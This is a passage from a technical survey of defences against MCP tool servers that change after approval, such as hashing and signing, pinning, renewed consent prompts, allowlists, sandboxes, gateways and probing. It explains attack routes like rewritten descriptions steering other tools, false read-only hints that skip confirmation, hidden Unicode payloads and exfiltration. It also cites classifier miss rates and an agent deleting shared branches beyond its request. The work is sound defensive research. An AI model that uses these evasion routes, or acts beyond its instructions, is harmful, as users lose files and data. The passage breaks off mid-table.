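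1. It verifies the signature with the publisher's public key and rejects the tool if the signature is invalid.
2. If it has never seen the tool, it asks the user to approve it.
3. If the version number is newer than the approved one, it asks again.
4. If the version number is the same but the hash differs, it reports possible tampering and asks again.
5. If the version number is older, it allows, warns about or blocks the tool, depending on the client's policy.
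6. After an approval, it stores the version, the hash and the permissions.

The fifth step covers the case where an older version is less safe than the current one, which a simple comparison of version numbers might miss. For example, GitHub's `create_repository` tool used to make new repositories public by default.

ETDI protects less well against changed code. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a wallpaper tool whose publisher changes its code to search the user's documents, without changing its name or version. They suggest including a hash of the tool's API contract, a formal description of the requests it accepts and the answers it gives. But the tool could search the documents without changing its contract. The publisher also supplies the hash, so a dishonest one could leave it unchanged. OAuth scopes would limit what the tool could do to an online account, but not which files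 a local program could read.

ETDI is a research proposal from June 2025. Bhatt and colleagues demonstrated it in a modified copy of MCP's Python SDK, but it is not part of the protocol.

SEP-1766, a smaller proposal from within the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project, would require servers to publish a SHA-256 hash for every tool so that clients could approve a particular version. It was still open on 1 May 2026, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), and the July revision did not include it. Under MCP's rules, a proposal without a sponsor becomes dormant after 180 days, though a new sponsor can revive it.

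A digest from the server can name a version, but the client has to compute the hash itself, because a malicious server could change the definition and keep sending the old digest. MCP Hangar, which makes software for managing MCP servers, has begun to implement the proposal without waiting for the standard. In its design, an administrator has to approve each new digest, because automatically accepting the first one seen would be a security risk. The administrator can also choose whether the software blocks a changed tool, issues a warning or only records the change.

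The most detailed proposal, Sharif's MCPS, would sign the tool definitions and every message between client and server. A "trust authority", which could be any organisation the client chooses to trust, would issue credentials that link a publisher's key to a web origin. MCPS has five levels of trust, from no verification to full verification with a security audit, and tool signatures are mandatory from the fourth level up. If a definition changes, the client warns the user at the middle levels and rejects the tool at the two highest.

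MCPS hashes only the name, description, input schema and author's origin, although its abstract refers to the "full tool object". It would probably catch four of jkelly-dev1's eight malicious changes: the two changes to the description, the new argument and the header property. It would miss the false annotation, the misleading title, the instruction in an undefined field and the edited remote schema. *mcpseal* hashes nearly the same fields, so it should miss the same changes.

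Expired domains also remain a problem. At the higher levels, the trust authority checks that a publisher controls the origin, but someone who registers a publisher's expired domain could pass that check and receive a new credential.

MCPS is still far from being a standard. The latest version, dated 21 August 2026, is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. The draft expires on 22 February 2027 unless Sharif renews it. The IETF's page listed the first version, from March, as an individual submission, meaning no working group had adopted it. The August version also relies on the opening handshake that MCP had removed a month earlier, so it would need changes to work with the current protocol.

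### When a pinned server still changes

None of these proposals checks the code of a local server. Corelight's tests showed that even specifying an exact version of the server's package may not keep that code from changing.

Zorz reports that James Lagermann of Corelight found the problem on an administrator's workstation in the company's lab. The configuration named one exact release of an MCP server and did not change for five weeks, but the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies in that time. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library and the MCP software kit.

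The cause was the launcher, uvx, which downloads a Python package and runs it with a single command. The server's developers had provided a lock file listing the exact version and hash of every dependency. uvx did not use this file and instead worked from a looser list of requirements, so it could install newer packages whenever it rebuilt the server's environment. One server started 162 times in a week, mostly from a stored copy, but uvx had still accumulated 19 builds of the same release.

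Frequent rebuilding raises the risk of downloading a hijacked package, because the launcher checks for new versions more often and is more likely to do so in the minutes or hours before someone removes the package. On this workstation, malicious code in any dependency would have had access to the servers' credentials for 11 management systems, including the firewall.

Corelight also reviewed 35 MCP servers from its lab and two vendors' catalogues. For 23 of them, the recommended installation method fetched dependencies from a public registry at every launch, or whenever someone installed the server or built an image of it. The sample is small and not random, so the proportion may differ elsewhere.

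With stricter pinning, the installed packages for five servers never changed over two weeks and 457 starts. Corelight fixed each server to an exact version of its source code, installed it once from a lock file with hashes, launched the installed copy directly and turned off update checks.

But frozen software also misses security fixes. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were older than the versions the launcher would have downloaded that day. Someone therefore has to watch for known flaws and update the lock file. Every night, Lagermann reviews the servers he maintains, and he installs any necessary updates the next morning. Few individual users are likely to do this.

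### What each check catches

The table applies these checks to the five ways filehelper could go from reading files to deleting them. Its entries are for a client that hashes the whole definition, withholds any tool without a stored hash and refuses unsigned definitions. An "outsider" is someone without the publisher's signing key. The last column applies only to local servers, because the user of a remote server has no package to pin.

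| Route | Hash of the definition | Signature on the definition | Package and dependencies pinned |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tool | Catches it | Catches it only if an outsider adds the tool | Blocks tools that arrive in an update, but not one already hidden in the installed program |
| Wider input schema | Catches it, unless the change is in a schema stored elsewhere | Catches it only if an outsider changes the definition | Blocks changes that arrive in an update, but the installed program could still switch schemas |
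| Rewritten description | Catches it | Catches it only if an outsider rewrites the text | Blocks changes that arrive in an update, but the installed program could still switch texts |
| Changed code | Misses it | Misses it | Blocks it, unless the program downloads more code while running |
| Steering another server's tool | Catches new text, but misses text that was there at approval | Catches it only if an outsider writes the text | Blocks text that arrives in an update, but not text already in the installed program |

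## Asking the user again when capabilities change

A changed hash shows that a tool's definition differs from the approved one, but somebody still has to decide whether the agent should use the new version. With renewed consent, the client withholds the changed tool, shows the user what changed and asks for approval again.

### The procedure

A client could do this in five steps:

1. It compares each newly fetched definition with the approved one.
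2. If something has changed, it works out which capabilities the change adds.
3. It suspends the new or changed tools by leaving their definitions out of the model's input. The agent keeps working with the rest.
4. It shows the user the difference between the old and new versions.
5. It records the user's decision, which applies only to this server, this exact definition and these capabilities, and expires at a set time or when the task ends.

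The second step is the hardest. If *A* is the set of capabilities the user has approved for a server and *N* is the set after the change, the client should ask about everything in *N* that is not in *A*. For filehelper, *A* is {read} and *N* is {read, delete}, so the client should ask about deleting. The client has to infer both sets mostly from text that the publisher wrote, and it is safest to assume that an unclear tool can do harm.

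The comparison should cover one server at a time. An agent with command-line access can already delete files, so if the comparison covered the whole agent, a server could add `delete_file` without the user being asked again.

Other servers still affect how dangerous a change is. A blog post by the Model Context Protocol maintainers cites Willison's "lethal trifecta", the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An agent that has the first two becomes much more dangerous when a server adds a tool for sending messages. The prompt asking the user to approve that tool should therefore mention that the agent can also read their private files.

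The third step has to happen before the model reads the new text. The client should also remember refusals and limit how often one server can trigger a question. Otherwise a publisher could keep making small changes until the user gave in.

### A good prompt and a poor one

In the earlier example, filehelper added `delete_file` at 9:12, while the agent was looking for old drafts. A poor prompt might look like this:

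```text
filehelper has a new version.
Continue using its tools?

[Allow]   [Always allow]   [Cancel]
```

The user can't tell from this that the new version deletes files. "Cancel" seems to mean giving up the reading tools as well, and "Always allow" might cover any tool the publisher adds later. A better prompt would be:

```text
filehelper has added a tool that can delete files.

Approved at 9:00:  list files, read files
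Added at 9:12:     delete files (delete_file)

The publisher's description, which nobody has checked:
"Delete one file. Use this to remove files the user no
longer needs."

If you refuse, the agent can still list and read files.

[Keep delete_file off]
[Allow for this task, but ask before each deletion]
[Show the full definition]
```

The client writes the first line of the permission request, which names the new capability, and shows the publisher's text as a quotation. A user who refuses loses nothing they already had, and approval applies only to the current task.

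The client doesn't have to interrupt the agent at 9:12. The agent can find the old drafts with its existing tools, and the user can judge the request better with a list of those drafts on the screen. But the client has to prompt the user itself, because the model can't request a tool whose definition it hasn't received.

Refusing blocks only the agent's calls, not anything that filehelper's own code does.

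### What MCP requires

Under the July 2026 Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, clients "should" ask for approval, make clear which tools the model can use, and show when the agent calls one. The specification has no provision for asking again when the tool list changes and sets no limit on how long an approval lasts.

Under the general principles in the November 2025 Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, applications must obtain explicit consent before they invoke any tool, and users should understand what a tool does before they authorize it. A user who approved `read_file` before its publisher rewrote it arguably no longer understands what it does. But MCP leaves it to clients to apply these principles.

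*Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* tested eight attacks with a real MCP client and server, and the protocol did not require a new approval in any of them. Only one of the eight changed a tool's definition after approval, so the finding depends on that case, although the result was the same with three server libraries. The finding is also limited to what the protocol requires, and a client can still choose to ask the user again. The paper also found that the text on the approval screen can differ from the text the model reads.

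The paper proposes two familiar remedies, pinning the approved definition and identifying tools by the server they come from, and two that concern the approval itself. The approval screen should show exactly what the model will receive, and mark or reject anything it can't display. The client should also ask the user to confirm any dangerous default value in an input schema, so that the agent doesn't use it without the user's knowledge.

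The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) added "incremental scope consent", which lets a client ask the user to grant an access token more permissions when a remote server needs them. These permissions control what the server can do to an online account, so the feature doesn't cover a rewritten tool description or a local server like filehelper.

### What annotations are worth

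Annotations might seem to solve the problem of working out what a tool can do. Besides a display title, MCP has had four of them since March 2025, and each is a yes-or-no hint from the publisher:

| Annotation | What "true" means | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify anything | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True |
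| `idempotentHint` | The agent can safely repeat a call with the same arguments | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside people, systems or content | True |

The defaults are deliberately cautious, so a client should assume a tool without annotations may make destructive changes and interact with external systems. This gives honest publishers a reason to label their harmless tools.

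Cautious defaults, however, can hide new capabilities. Neither `read_file` nor `delete_file` in filehelper has annotations, so a client that relied on annotations would class both as possibly destructive and conclude that `delete_file` added nothing new. This problem would be common, since most tools in Afsar's sample had no annotations.

MCP's maintainers disagreed from the start about how useful annotations are if the server can lie. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but questioned what they could do with it otherwise. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even the title. The maintainers compromised by calling every annotation a hint, requiring clients to distrust hints from untrusted servers, and letting each client decide how much weight to give them.

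The maintainers' blog post suggests asking whether a hint is still useful when its source is untrusted. A false title only puts a bad label on the screen, but a false `readOnlyHint` can lead the client to skip a confirmation. A malicious publisher would therefore have good reason to set it on a tool that deletes files.

Clients differ in how they treat this hint. Visual Studio Code's *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot* warns developers that annotations do not grant permission and that `readOnlyHint` may not bypass approval. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, gives the hint more weight, according to *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Vaughan, 2026). It checks `readOnlyHint` first, and if the hint is true, it skips the check for whether the tool is destructive and may approve the call automatically.

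Accepting hints only from trusted servers doesn't solve this either. According to the maintainers, most clients treat a server as trusted once the user installs it. But a rug pull, like postmark-mcp's, comes from a server the user has already installed.

A client can still use annotations as warnings. If a publisher labels a new tool destructive, the client can take the label seriously, because a publisher gains little by exaggerating the danger. But the client should not skip asking the user because a label says the tool is harmless.

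Several proposals would add more annotations, such as ones that mark tools handling private data or untrusted content. A Model Context Protocol interest group is reviewing them, and its April 2026 charter still lists the relationship between annotations, trust and human approval as an open question. Better annotations would help clients explain honest changes, but a dishonest publisher could falsify them too.

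### Do people read the prompts?

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives 93%. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

In an experiment described in the 2026 post, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

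The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after seeing 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had less at stake than people working on their own projects. But low stakes make it harder to explain the decline within sessions, because they were the same throughout. The decline does fit the usual account of prompt fatigue.

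Many users avoid the prompts. By Anthropic's count, 62% of Claude Code users have either used the mode that bypasses permissions or told the client not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode.

None of these figures concern prompts about changed tools. If users caught malicious changes at the same rate as the testers caught dangerous commands, asking again would stop about one in seven malicious changes. Users might catch more, because these prompts would be rarer. If tools changed as often as registry records do, a user with 100 approved tools would see about 12 prompts a month, whereas Anthropic says that permission prompts can require dozens or hundreds of decisions a day.

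Some evidence suggests that people pay more attention to larger, less frequent questions. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. However, they may reject a plan because they want the work done differently, rather than because of security concerns. A client could at least make a prompt about a new capability look different from an ordinary permission prompt, so that users don't dismiss it out of habit.

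### Asking only when capabilities grow

Since users' attention is limited, a client could ask them again only when a change lets a server do more. Corrected spelling, clearer descriptions and removed tools would then go through without a prompt. Mobile platforms similarly ask for permission again when an update changes what an app declares it can do, as *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* points out. However, a phone's operating system also enforces permissions, while nothing in MCP makes a tool keep to its definition.

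If the client asked only about new tools and schema changes that let the agent do more, it would still ask about at least 45% of the changes that Ameur and colleagues found. Asking only about new tools and schema changes known to affect security would lower the share to 34%. Combining all the changes in one update into a single prompt would probably reduce interruptions more.

The rule is also weak against changes that look minor. In the same data, 28% of the changes affected only a description or title. A client that checked only for new capabilities would pass all of these to the model without asking the user. The malicious change in Invariant Labs' WhatsApp attack was of this kind.

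There are five ways filehelper could go from reading files to deleting them, and the rule reliably covers only adding a new tool. It covers widening a schema if the client recognises that an argument like `after_reading` can delete files. It doesn't cover rewriting a description, steering another server's tool, or changing code.

Clients can reduce this weakness by treating new text separately from new capabilities. If only a tool's description has changed, the client can keep giving the model the approved version and leave the new one for later review. Calls with the same arguments will usually still work, so the client doesn't need to prompt the user immediately, and a malicious description never reaches the model. But the old description may no longer be accurate. For instance, an agent might rely on a default setting that the publisher has since changed.

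### How current clients treat changed tools

ChatGPT already keeps old tool definitions in some settings. According to a reply to Shay-NoodleSeed in the OpenAI developer forum thread *MCP App updates / notification*, ChatGPT uses a "frozen" snapshot of an approved app's tools, and an administrator has to refresh the app and publish the changes before users get them. This keeps unreviewed descriptions away from the model, but users may get errors if the server's new version no longer accepts the old calls. ChatGPT doesn't notify users that an update is waiting or administrators that one needs review.

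OpenAI reviews public apps. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, jbrodriguez asked why an edited tool description had not appeared and was told that any change to a tool's name, description or schema needs a new version, a new scan and another review. In developer mode, users decide when to update an app instead. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode* describes a page where they can refresh an app to fetch new tools and descriptions, and switch individual tools on or off.

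According to Anthropic's manual, Claude Code now fetches the new tool list automatically when it receives a notification of a change. A Cursor user had earlier reported that Claude Code ignored changes during a session. The manual describes no separate step for approving the new definitions, so the user's permission settings determine what happens when the agent calls an added tool. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that change files or reach the network, while in auto mode a second model reviews such actions instead.

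A broad permission can remove both checks. According to Anthropic's guide to permissions, a rule ending in an asterisk can match every tool from one server. If the user had allowed `mcp__filehelper__*` when filehelper could only read, the rule would also match `delete_file`. JFrog's *Configure Tool Policies* describes a similar setting, "Allow all tools", which explicitly includes tools that a server adds in future updates.

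The default matters most for developers who never considered that a server might add a tool. Anthropic's *Permission policies*, part of the documentation for its hosted agents, says that MCP tools require approval by default so that new ones can't run unapproved. Cline's *permission handling* describes the opposite default in its developer kit, where any tool missing from the developer's list of policies is enabled and needs no approval. A tool that the server adds later will usually be missing from that list, so it can run without approval.

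Even Anthropic's cautious default does not fully renew the user's consent. The user sees a request to use the tool after the model has read the new definition, and the request does not compare the tool's old and new versions.

Clients also differ in how long an approval lasts. In April 2026, a Cursor user complained in *Per-chat session approval for MCP tools* that the editor offered only approval for one call or permanent approval. The user also wanted an option that lasted until the end of the chat. TrueFoundry's commercial gateway between agents and servers lets administrators set how long an approval remains valid and who may give it, according to its documentation, *mcp tool approval*.

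### When nobody is there to ask

Many agents run overnight or as part of an automated system, with nobody watching. Tools can change during these runs too, and Claude Code fetches a changed tool list even in non-interactive mode. The client then has to refuse the new capability, wait for a person, or follow a policy set beforehand.

**Refusing** is the safest choice when the original approval didn't cover the capability. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, non-interactive runs of Claude Code normally start in Manual mode, which denies any call that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for it in advance. If filehelper gained its delete tool during such a run, the agent could still find the old drafts and list them in its final report. Under Docker's *MCP access policies*, a gateway also denies a call that needs approval if the client can't return a confirmation.

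**Waiting** for the user's answer means the agent may still finish the task. Anthropic's hosted agents pause when a call needs approval and wait indefinitely, and the developer can arrange for a notification. This suits work without a deadline, but an agent that pauses just after midnight may still be waiting in the morning.

The tool could change again while the user is deciding. Docker's gateway re-evaluates the request after the user confirms it and denies it if something has changed. A client that waits for renewed consent should also compare the definition again before it runs the tool, to make sure it is the version the user approved.

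**A preset policy** lets the agent continue without asking a person. It can be a list that allows, for example, `list_files` and `read_file` and denies everything else. A list of exact names blocks any tool with a new name, but it also needs the hashes of the approved definitions, or it would still allow `read_file` after its definition changed. A policy that allows any new tool labelled read-only would again depend on the publisher's honesty.

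The policy can also let another model decide. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews the user's requests and the agent's proposed tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's own explanations or the results of tool calls, so neither can persuade it to approve a call. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" of a software project, and the agent tried to delete a group of branches from the shared copy. The classifier is meant to block this because the request was vague and the action irreversible. By the same reasoning, "tidy up the folder" shouldn't be enough to authorize filehelper's deletions.

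In Anthropic's original tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond an agent's instructions, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had approved. For example, it might treat approval of one action as covering a similar one. The classifier has since changed, and in the 2026 experiment it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the human testers saw. The classifier alone blocked 800 commands, and the testers alone blocked six.

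Those tests covered dangerous actions but did not cover changed definitions. A classifier that judges each call separately might allow a harmful call that looks routine, such as an email with an extra recipient. It also relies on messages being correctly attributed to the user. Anthropic warns developers of hosted agents that if they pass on a customer's text as a user message, the automatic check will treat that text as the user's wishes and may allow a call it would otherwise deny.

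When the classifier blocks a call, the agent can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops and asks the user. In a non-interactive run it has nobody to ask, so it ends the run.

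## Limiting what a tool call can do

A malicious tool definition can get past a scanner, a hash check and a tired user. Other defences still restrict the agent's calls or the server's access, however the definition is worded.

| Limit | What it checks | Where it runs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen tool list | Whether the tool was available when the task began | Client | New tools have to wait for the next task |
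| Allowlist | Whether the tool's name is on a list of permitted tools | Client or gateway | Tasks fail if they need an unlisted tool |
| Scoped token | Whether the token permits the operation | The online service | More requests for permission |
| Sandbox | Which files and programs the server uses | The user's machine | Someone has to work out what each server needs |
| Network limit | Which addresses the server contacts | Sandbox or firewall | The list of addresses needs upkeep |
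| Per-call rule | The tool and the arguments of each call | Client or gateway | Someone has to write the rules, and they block some legitimate calls |
| Reversible deletion | Whether a copy exists before a file goes | Client, gateway or storage service | Storage, and conflicts with later work |

A gateway is a program that sits between the client and its servers and inspects the traffic.

### Choosing the tools for each task

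A client that freezes its tool list gives the model the same definitions throughout a task. If filehelper announces `delete_file` at 9:12, the client holds it back until the next task. The client has to freeze whole definitions, not just names. Freezing also means that servers that add tools when the user signs in won't fully work until the next task. The July 2026 revision of MCP reduces this problem, because servers that follow it may no longer add tools as a side effect of another request.

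A frozen list still contains every tool the agent had at the start, and an allowlist can narrow it. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) tested a system in which a language model writes a new allowlist for each task. The model sees the user's request and a catalogue of tools, but no outside content. Shavit applied the lists to logged runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the results of tool calls. The table covers 76 tasks.

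| Limits on the agent | Attacks that still succeeded | Harmless tasks with at least one call stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | None |
| Allowlist | 9.6% | 16.2% |
| Allowlist, but the agent may always read the user's own data | 9.6% | 8.8% |
| The same, plus rules on arguments | 4.3% | 25.4% |
| The same, plus rules on the order of calls | 2.0% | 31.6% |

Letting the agent read the user's own data almost halved the number of interrupted tasks and let no more attacks succeed, because the harm came from a later step that wrote or sent something. Rules on arguments prevented about half of the remaining attacks but interrupted nearly three times as many harmless tasks. Shavit reports that this version blocked 8.8% of tasks, but the 4.3% attack rate assumes that the client also withholds calls flagged for review, so 25.4% is the fairer figure for tasks interrupted. A second model can reduce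 these interruptions by reviewing flagged calls, which takes about 3.6 seconds per call. In one test, it released seven of 28 harmless calls and none of 226 harmful ones.

Replaying logs probably exaggerates both the benefits and the drawbacks, since a live agent might find another way to reach the attacker's goal or the user's. AgentDojo tested live agents with its own tool filter, which also has a model choose the tools in advance. With the filter, attacks succeeded in 6.5% of runs, and the agent completed 69.7% of harmless tasks, compared with 67.1% without it.

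All these results are for GPT-4o, an older model. When Shavit tried 20 attacks on GPT-5.2 without any defence, none succeeded. Shavit's system also depends on the tool catalogue being trustworthy. The model that writes the allowlist reads the tools' descriptions, so a poisoned description could lead it to include a malicious tool.

### Limiting what a server can reach

An allowlist controls the agent's calls but not the server's own code. Tokens and sandboxes restrict both, as in the earlier case of a remote filehelper with a read-only token. However, a token can only be as narrow as the permissions the service offers, and some tasks will need a broader token.

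For local servers, *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends containers with a read-only file system, write access to named folders only, and a list of permitted network addresses. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) describes a stricter environment for tools compiled to WebAssembly, a portable program format. This environment exposes one data folder and a few chosen settings, and blocks or controls network access by default. Servers that can't run as WebAssembly still need an ordinary sandbox such as Docker.

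The difficult part is deciding which permissions each server needs, because too few will break the server and too many leave room for an attack. In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025) generated permission lists from servers' source code, modelling them on Android app permissions. They sent 96 of these lists to the servers' developers, and those who replied judged 80.9% correct without changes. Enforcing the permissions added 0.6 milliseconds on average.

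Network limits stop a server from contacting an unexpected address. Bühler and colleagues give the example of a Google Maps server whose code quietly replaces Google's address with an attacker's. A sandbox that permits only Google's address would block the connection. A similar limit would not have stopped postmark-mcp, because it sent the stolen emails through the email service it was supposed to use.

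### Rules for individual calls

Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025) is a draft specification for a gateway that checks every call in a fixed order:

1. If the tool's name is on the deny list, the gateway refuses the call.
2. If there is an allowlist and the name is not on it, the gateway refuses the call.
3. If the tool is on a list of sensitive tools, the gateway asks an approval function supplied by the developer. It refuses the call if the function does not approve or does not exist.
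4. If the agent has used up its quota, by default 100 calls in five minutes, the gateway refuses the call.
5. Otherwise, it sends the call to the server.

The gateway records each decision and the call's arguments, and refuses the call if a check fails to run. It also scans replies for malicious instructions and leaked credentials.

The allowlist is empty by default, and an empty allowlist permits every tool, so a developer who sets no lists would let filehelper's `delete_file` through. The quota wouldn't help, since the agent would delete only four files.

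The lists contain only tool names. If two servers both offer `delete_file`, the gateway can't distinguish them unless the names have prefixes or each server has its own policy. A built-in filter checks the arguments for dangerous patterns, but a rule about which files the agent may delete would have to go in the approval function.

The specification also includes a detector for changed definitions. It rates a new tool as a warning but a rewritten description as informational. A separate scanner in the specification rates any changed description as critical. A team that acted only on the detector's warnings would miss the kind of change used in the WhatsApp attack.

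Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, tested more detailed rules. Each grant of permission specifies who may perform which action on which resource, such as a particular file, and can expire. User approval cannot replace a missing grant. Liu built two controllers that enforce these rules in different ways. Both blocked all 18 scripted violations and completed all 25 legitimate workflows. Liu also wrote the test cases, so the perfect scores mainly confirm that the controllers work as designed.

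Liu then ran 24 AgentDojo tasks with a live DeepSeek model. Without protection, the model carried out four of the attackers' goals. Both controllers blocked every call that served an attacker. One controller added about 0.3 milliseconds to copying a file. The grants came from the benchmark's reference solutions, and Liu notes that grants this strict can block legitimate variations.

These rules don't cover the content of a permitted message. If the agent may read a confidential file and may email a certain address, it can email the file's text to that address. Liu's remedy is to give the agent a reference to the file instead of its text, so that it can pass the file only to approved destinations. The agent then can't summarise the file, because it can't read the text.

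### Undoing a deletion

If a harmful deletion gets past every check, a saved copy may still let the user recover. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that saves a file before the agent overwrites or deletes it. *enclawed* (2026) keeps records of how to reverse recent actions. By default, these records can take up half of the computer's memory, and once a record is removed, its action becomes permanent. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer could reverse outside effects such as payments or deletions.

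Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring exactly what was there before:

- A complete copy of the earlier state exists.
- The agent or user can restore it without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed version.

Restoring a saved copy of a file can also destroy newer work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, added a later edit by someone else, and then undid the agent's change. Restoring the whole saved file erased the later edit in all eight tests. A method that merged the versions kept the later edit when the two edits were in different paragraphs, and left the decision to a person when both were on the same line. Restoring a deleted file could cause a similar problem if someone has since created a new one with the same name.

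Waghmare and Sufi found that knowing which actions were reversible would not have reduced the number of approval requests in 1,209 recorded harmless runs. A policy based on reversibility would have produced 1,904 requests, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule that required approval before every write. Most of the agent's changes apparently did not qualify as fully reversible.

### Two deletions compared

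Suppose every limit is in place during the earlier timeline, in which the agent deletes four files with filehelper's new tool. The allowlist contains filehelper's two reading tools and the tools of the company's shared drive, including its delete tool. The sandbox lets filehelper read the project folder but not write to it. A per-call rule lets the agent delete files only from folders called `old-drafts`, and the four files are elsewhere.

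In the second case, filehelper has no delete tool, but it influences how the model uses the shared drive's delete tool. In the earlier example, its description includes an instruction to delete the shared copy of a file first. The user accepted that description before the task began.

| Limit | filehelper's `delete_file` | The shared drive's delete tool |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen tool list | **Stops here** | Passes, because the tool was there from the start |
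| Allowlist | Would stop it | Passes, because the tool is on the list |
| Scoped token | No effect, because filehelper is local | Passes, because the drive's token permits deletion |
| Sandbox around filehelper | Would stop it | No effect, because the drive is outside the sandbox |
| Network limit on filehelper | No effect, because the deletion needs no network | No effect, because the call goes from the client to the drive |
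| Per-call rule | Would stop it | **Stops here** |
| Saved copy | Would allow recovery | Would allow recovery |

The first attempt fails immediately because the client froze its tool list. Without the freeze, three later limits would have stopped it. Those limits matter because freezing doesn't help if filehelper adds the tool just before a task starts.

The second attempt gets much further because every tool-level check examines a tool that the user did approve. An allowlist written for the task could stop it earlier, since tidying a local folder doesn't require the shared drive. Giving each server its own context would also keep filehelper's text away from the model that calls the drive. But if the user had asked the agent to tidy the drive's `old-drafts` folder, and the attacker wanted a file from that folder deleted, the call would pass every check in the table and the file could be recovered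 only from the saved copy.

A changed version of `read_file` that secretly deletes each file after reading it would pass the frozen list, the allowlist and the per-call rule, because the call looks like a read. The sandbox would block the deletion. Without the sandbox, there might be no saved copy to restore, because a client that makes copies only before deletions would not make one before an apparent read.

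### Testing a tool's behaviour

ProbeID, a method from Chen and colleagues, tries to detect changed code by testing the tool. While the tool is still trusted, ProbeID sends it up to 512 test inputs, or probes, that fit its input schema, and stores the answers. It removes details that vary harmlessly, such as timestamps. Before the agent later uses the tool, ProbeID sends some or all of the same probes again and compares the answers. It refuses the tool if

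*D* > *s* + √(ln(2/*δ*) / 2*m*),

where *D* is the average difference from the stored answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *m* is the number of probes. The tool's normal variation is *s*, and *δ* is the accepted probability of error, set at 5%. For a tool that normally never varies, *D* has to exceed 0.24 with 32 probes or 0.06 with 512. With a single probe the threshold is 1.36, which *D* can never reach, so the tool always passes.

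Chen and colleagues repeated the same probes 11 times over 77 days on 16 published servers. This is how they found the seven tools, out of 59, that changed despite fixed server versions. The changes took different forms:

- Three weather tools returned new data, as they should.
- A tool that recommends Amazon Web Services documentation drifted gradually, from a difference of 0.10 after one day to 1.00 after 55 days.
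- Three tools worded their error messages differently after a reinstallation, probably because it brought in a newer version of a supporting library.

None of these changes suggests malice. Chen and colleagues applied the test to the last snapshot, with at most 32 probes per tool. It made 416 probe calls and accepted 55 of the 59 tools. Three of the four refused tools were among the seven that had changed, and the fourth was refused because of a timeout. The test therefore accepted four changed tools, three of which had only one probe each. The 55 acceptances don't measure accuracy, because the sample contained no known attacks.

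A second experiment did include malicious changes. Chen and colleagues replaced four servers with versions that returned some wrong answers but kept the same definitions, then had an agent work on 16 tasks with them.

| Test before use | Wrong answers given to the agent | Tasks affected | Calls refused | Probe calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 of 1,476 | 15 of 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Up to 512 probes, measuring how much answers differ | 20 of 1,159 | 9 of 16 | 102 | 126,428 |
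| Up to 32 probes, counting any difference | 22 of 1,138 | 8 of 16 | 84 | 8,412 |

Neither version of the test refused a call to a genuine server. The version that made fewer probe calls protected the agent about as well as the other, but it still made about seven for every ordinary tool call. Recording the trusted answers for it had taken another 152,348 calls.

The benchmark scored every task as successful, with or without the test, so refusing calls caused no measured loss of useful work. But this means the benchmark also scored the wrong answers as successful.

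All the remaining errors came from two tools whose probes never triggered the changed behaviour. One tool calculated a property of a stored table of numbers, but its probes referred to tables that did not exist, so the genuine and malicious versions returned the same error message.

### What probes cannot safely test

Probes run the tool, so a realistic probe of `delete_file` deletes a file. A probe that names a missing file is safe but tests only the error message. Probing the altered `read_file` on the user's own documents would cause the deletion that the test was meant to detect. Probing tools that send emails or make payments raises the same problem. Chen and colleagues probed only read-only tools on the published servers, and they recommend a resettable sandbox or a dry-run mode for tools that change something.

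Resetting also matters for accuracy. In one test, a counter tool added to a running total with every call, so even the genuine version stopped matching its earlier results. ProbeID reached no decision in any of the 30 trials, but it identified the genuine tool every time when each test started from a fresh copy of the server.

For a local filehelper, a client could create a folder of dummy files, call `delete_file` on one and check that the others remain. It can't reset a remote server this way, so it would need a test account or the operator's cooperation. A malicious server might also detect the dummy files and do harm only when given real ones. ProbeID can't detect a side effect that never shows in the tool's answer, such as postmark-mcp's extra recipient.

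### Which layers have defences

*MCP-DPT* compares 13 defences with 49 attacks and assigns each attack to the layer of the system best placed to prevent it. The table shows, for each layer, the share of its attacks that the defences could address.

| Layer | Attacks | Best single defence | Average of the 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
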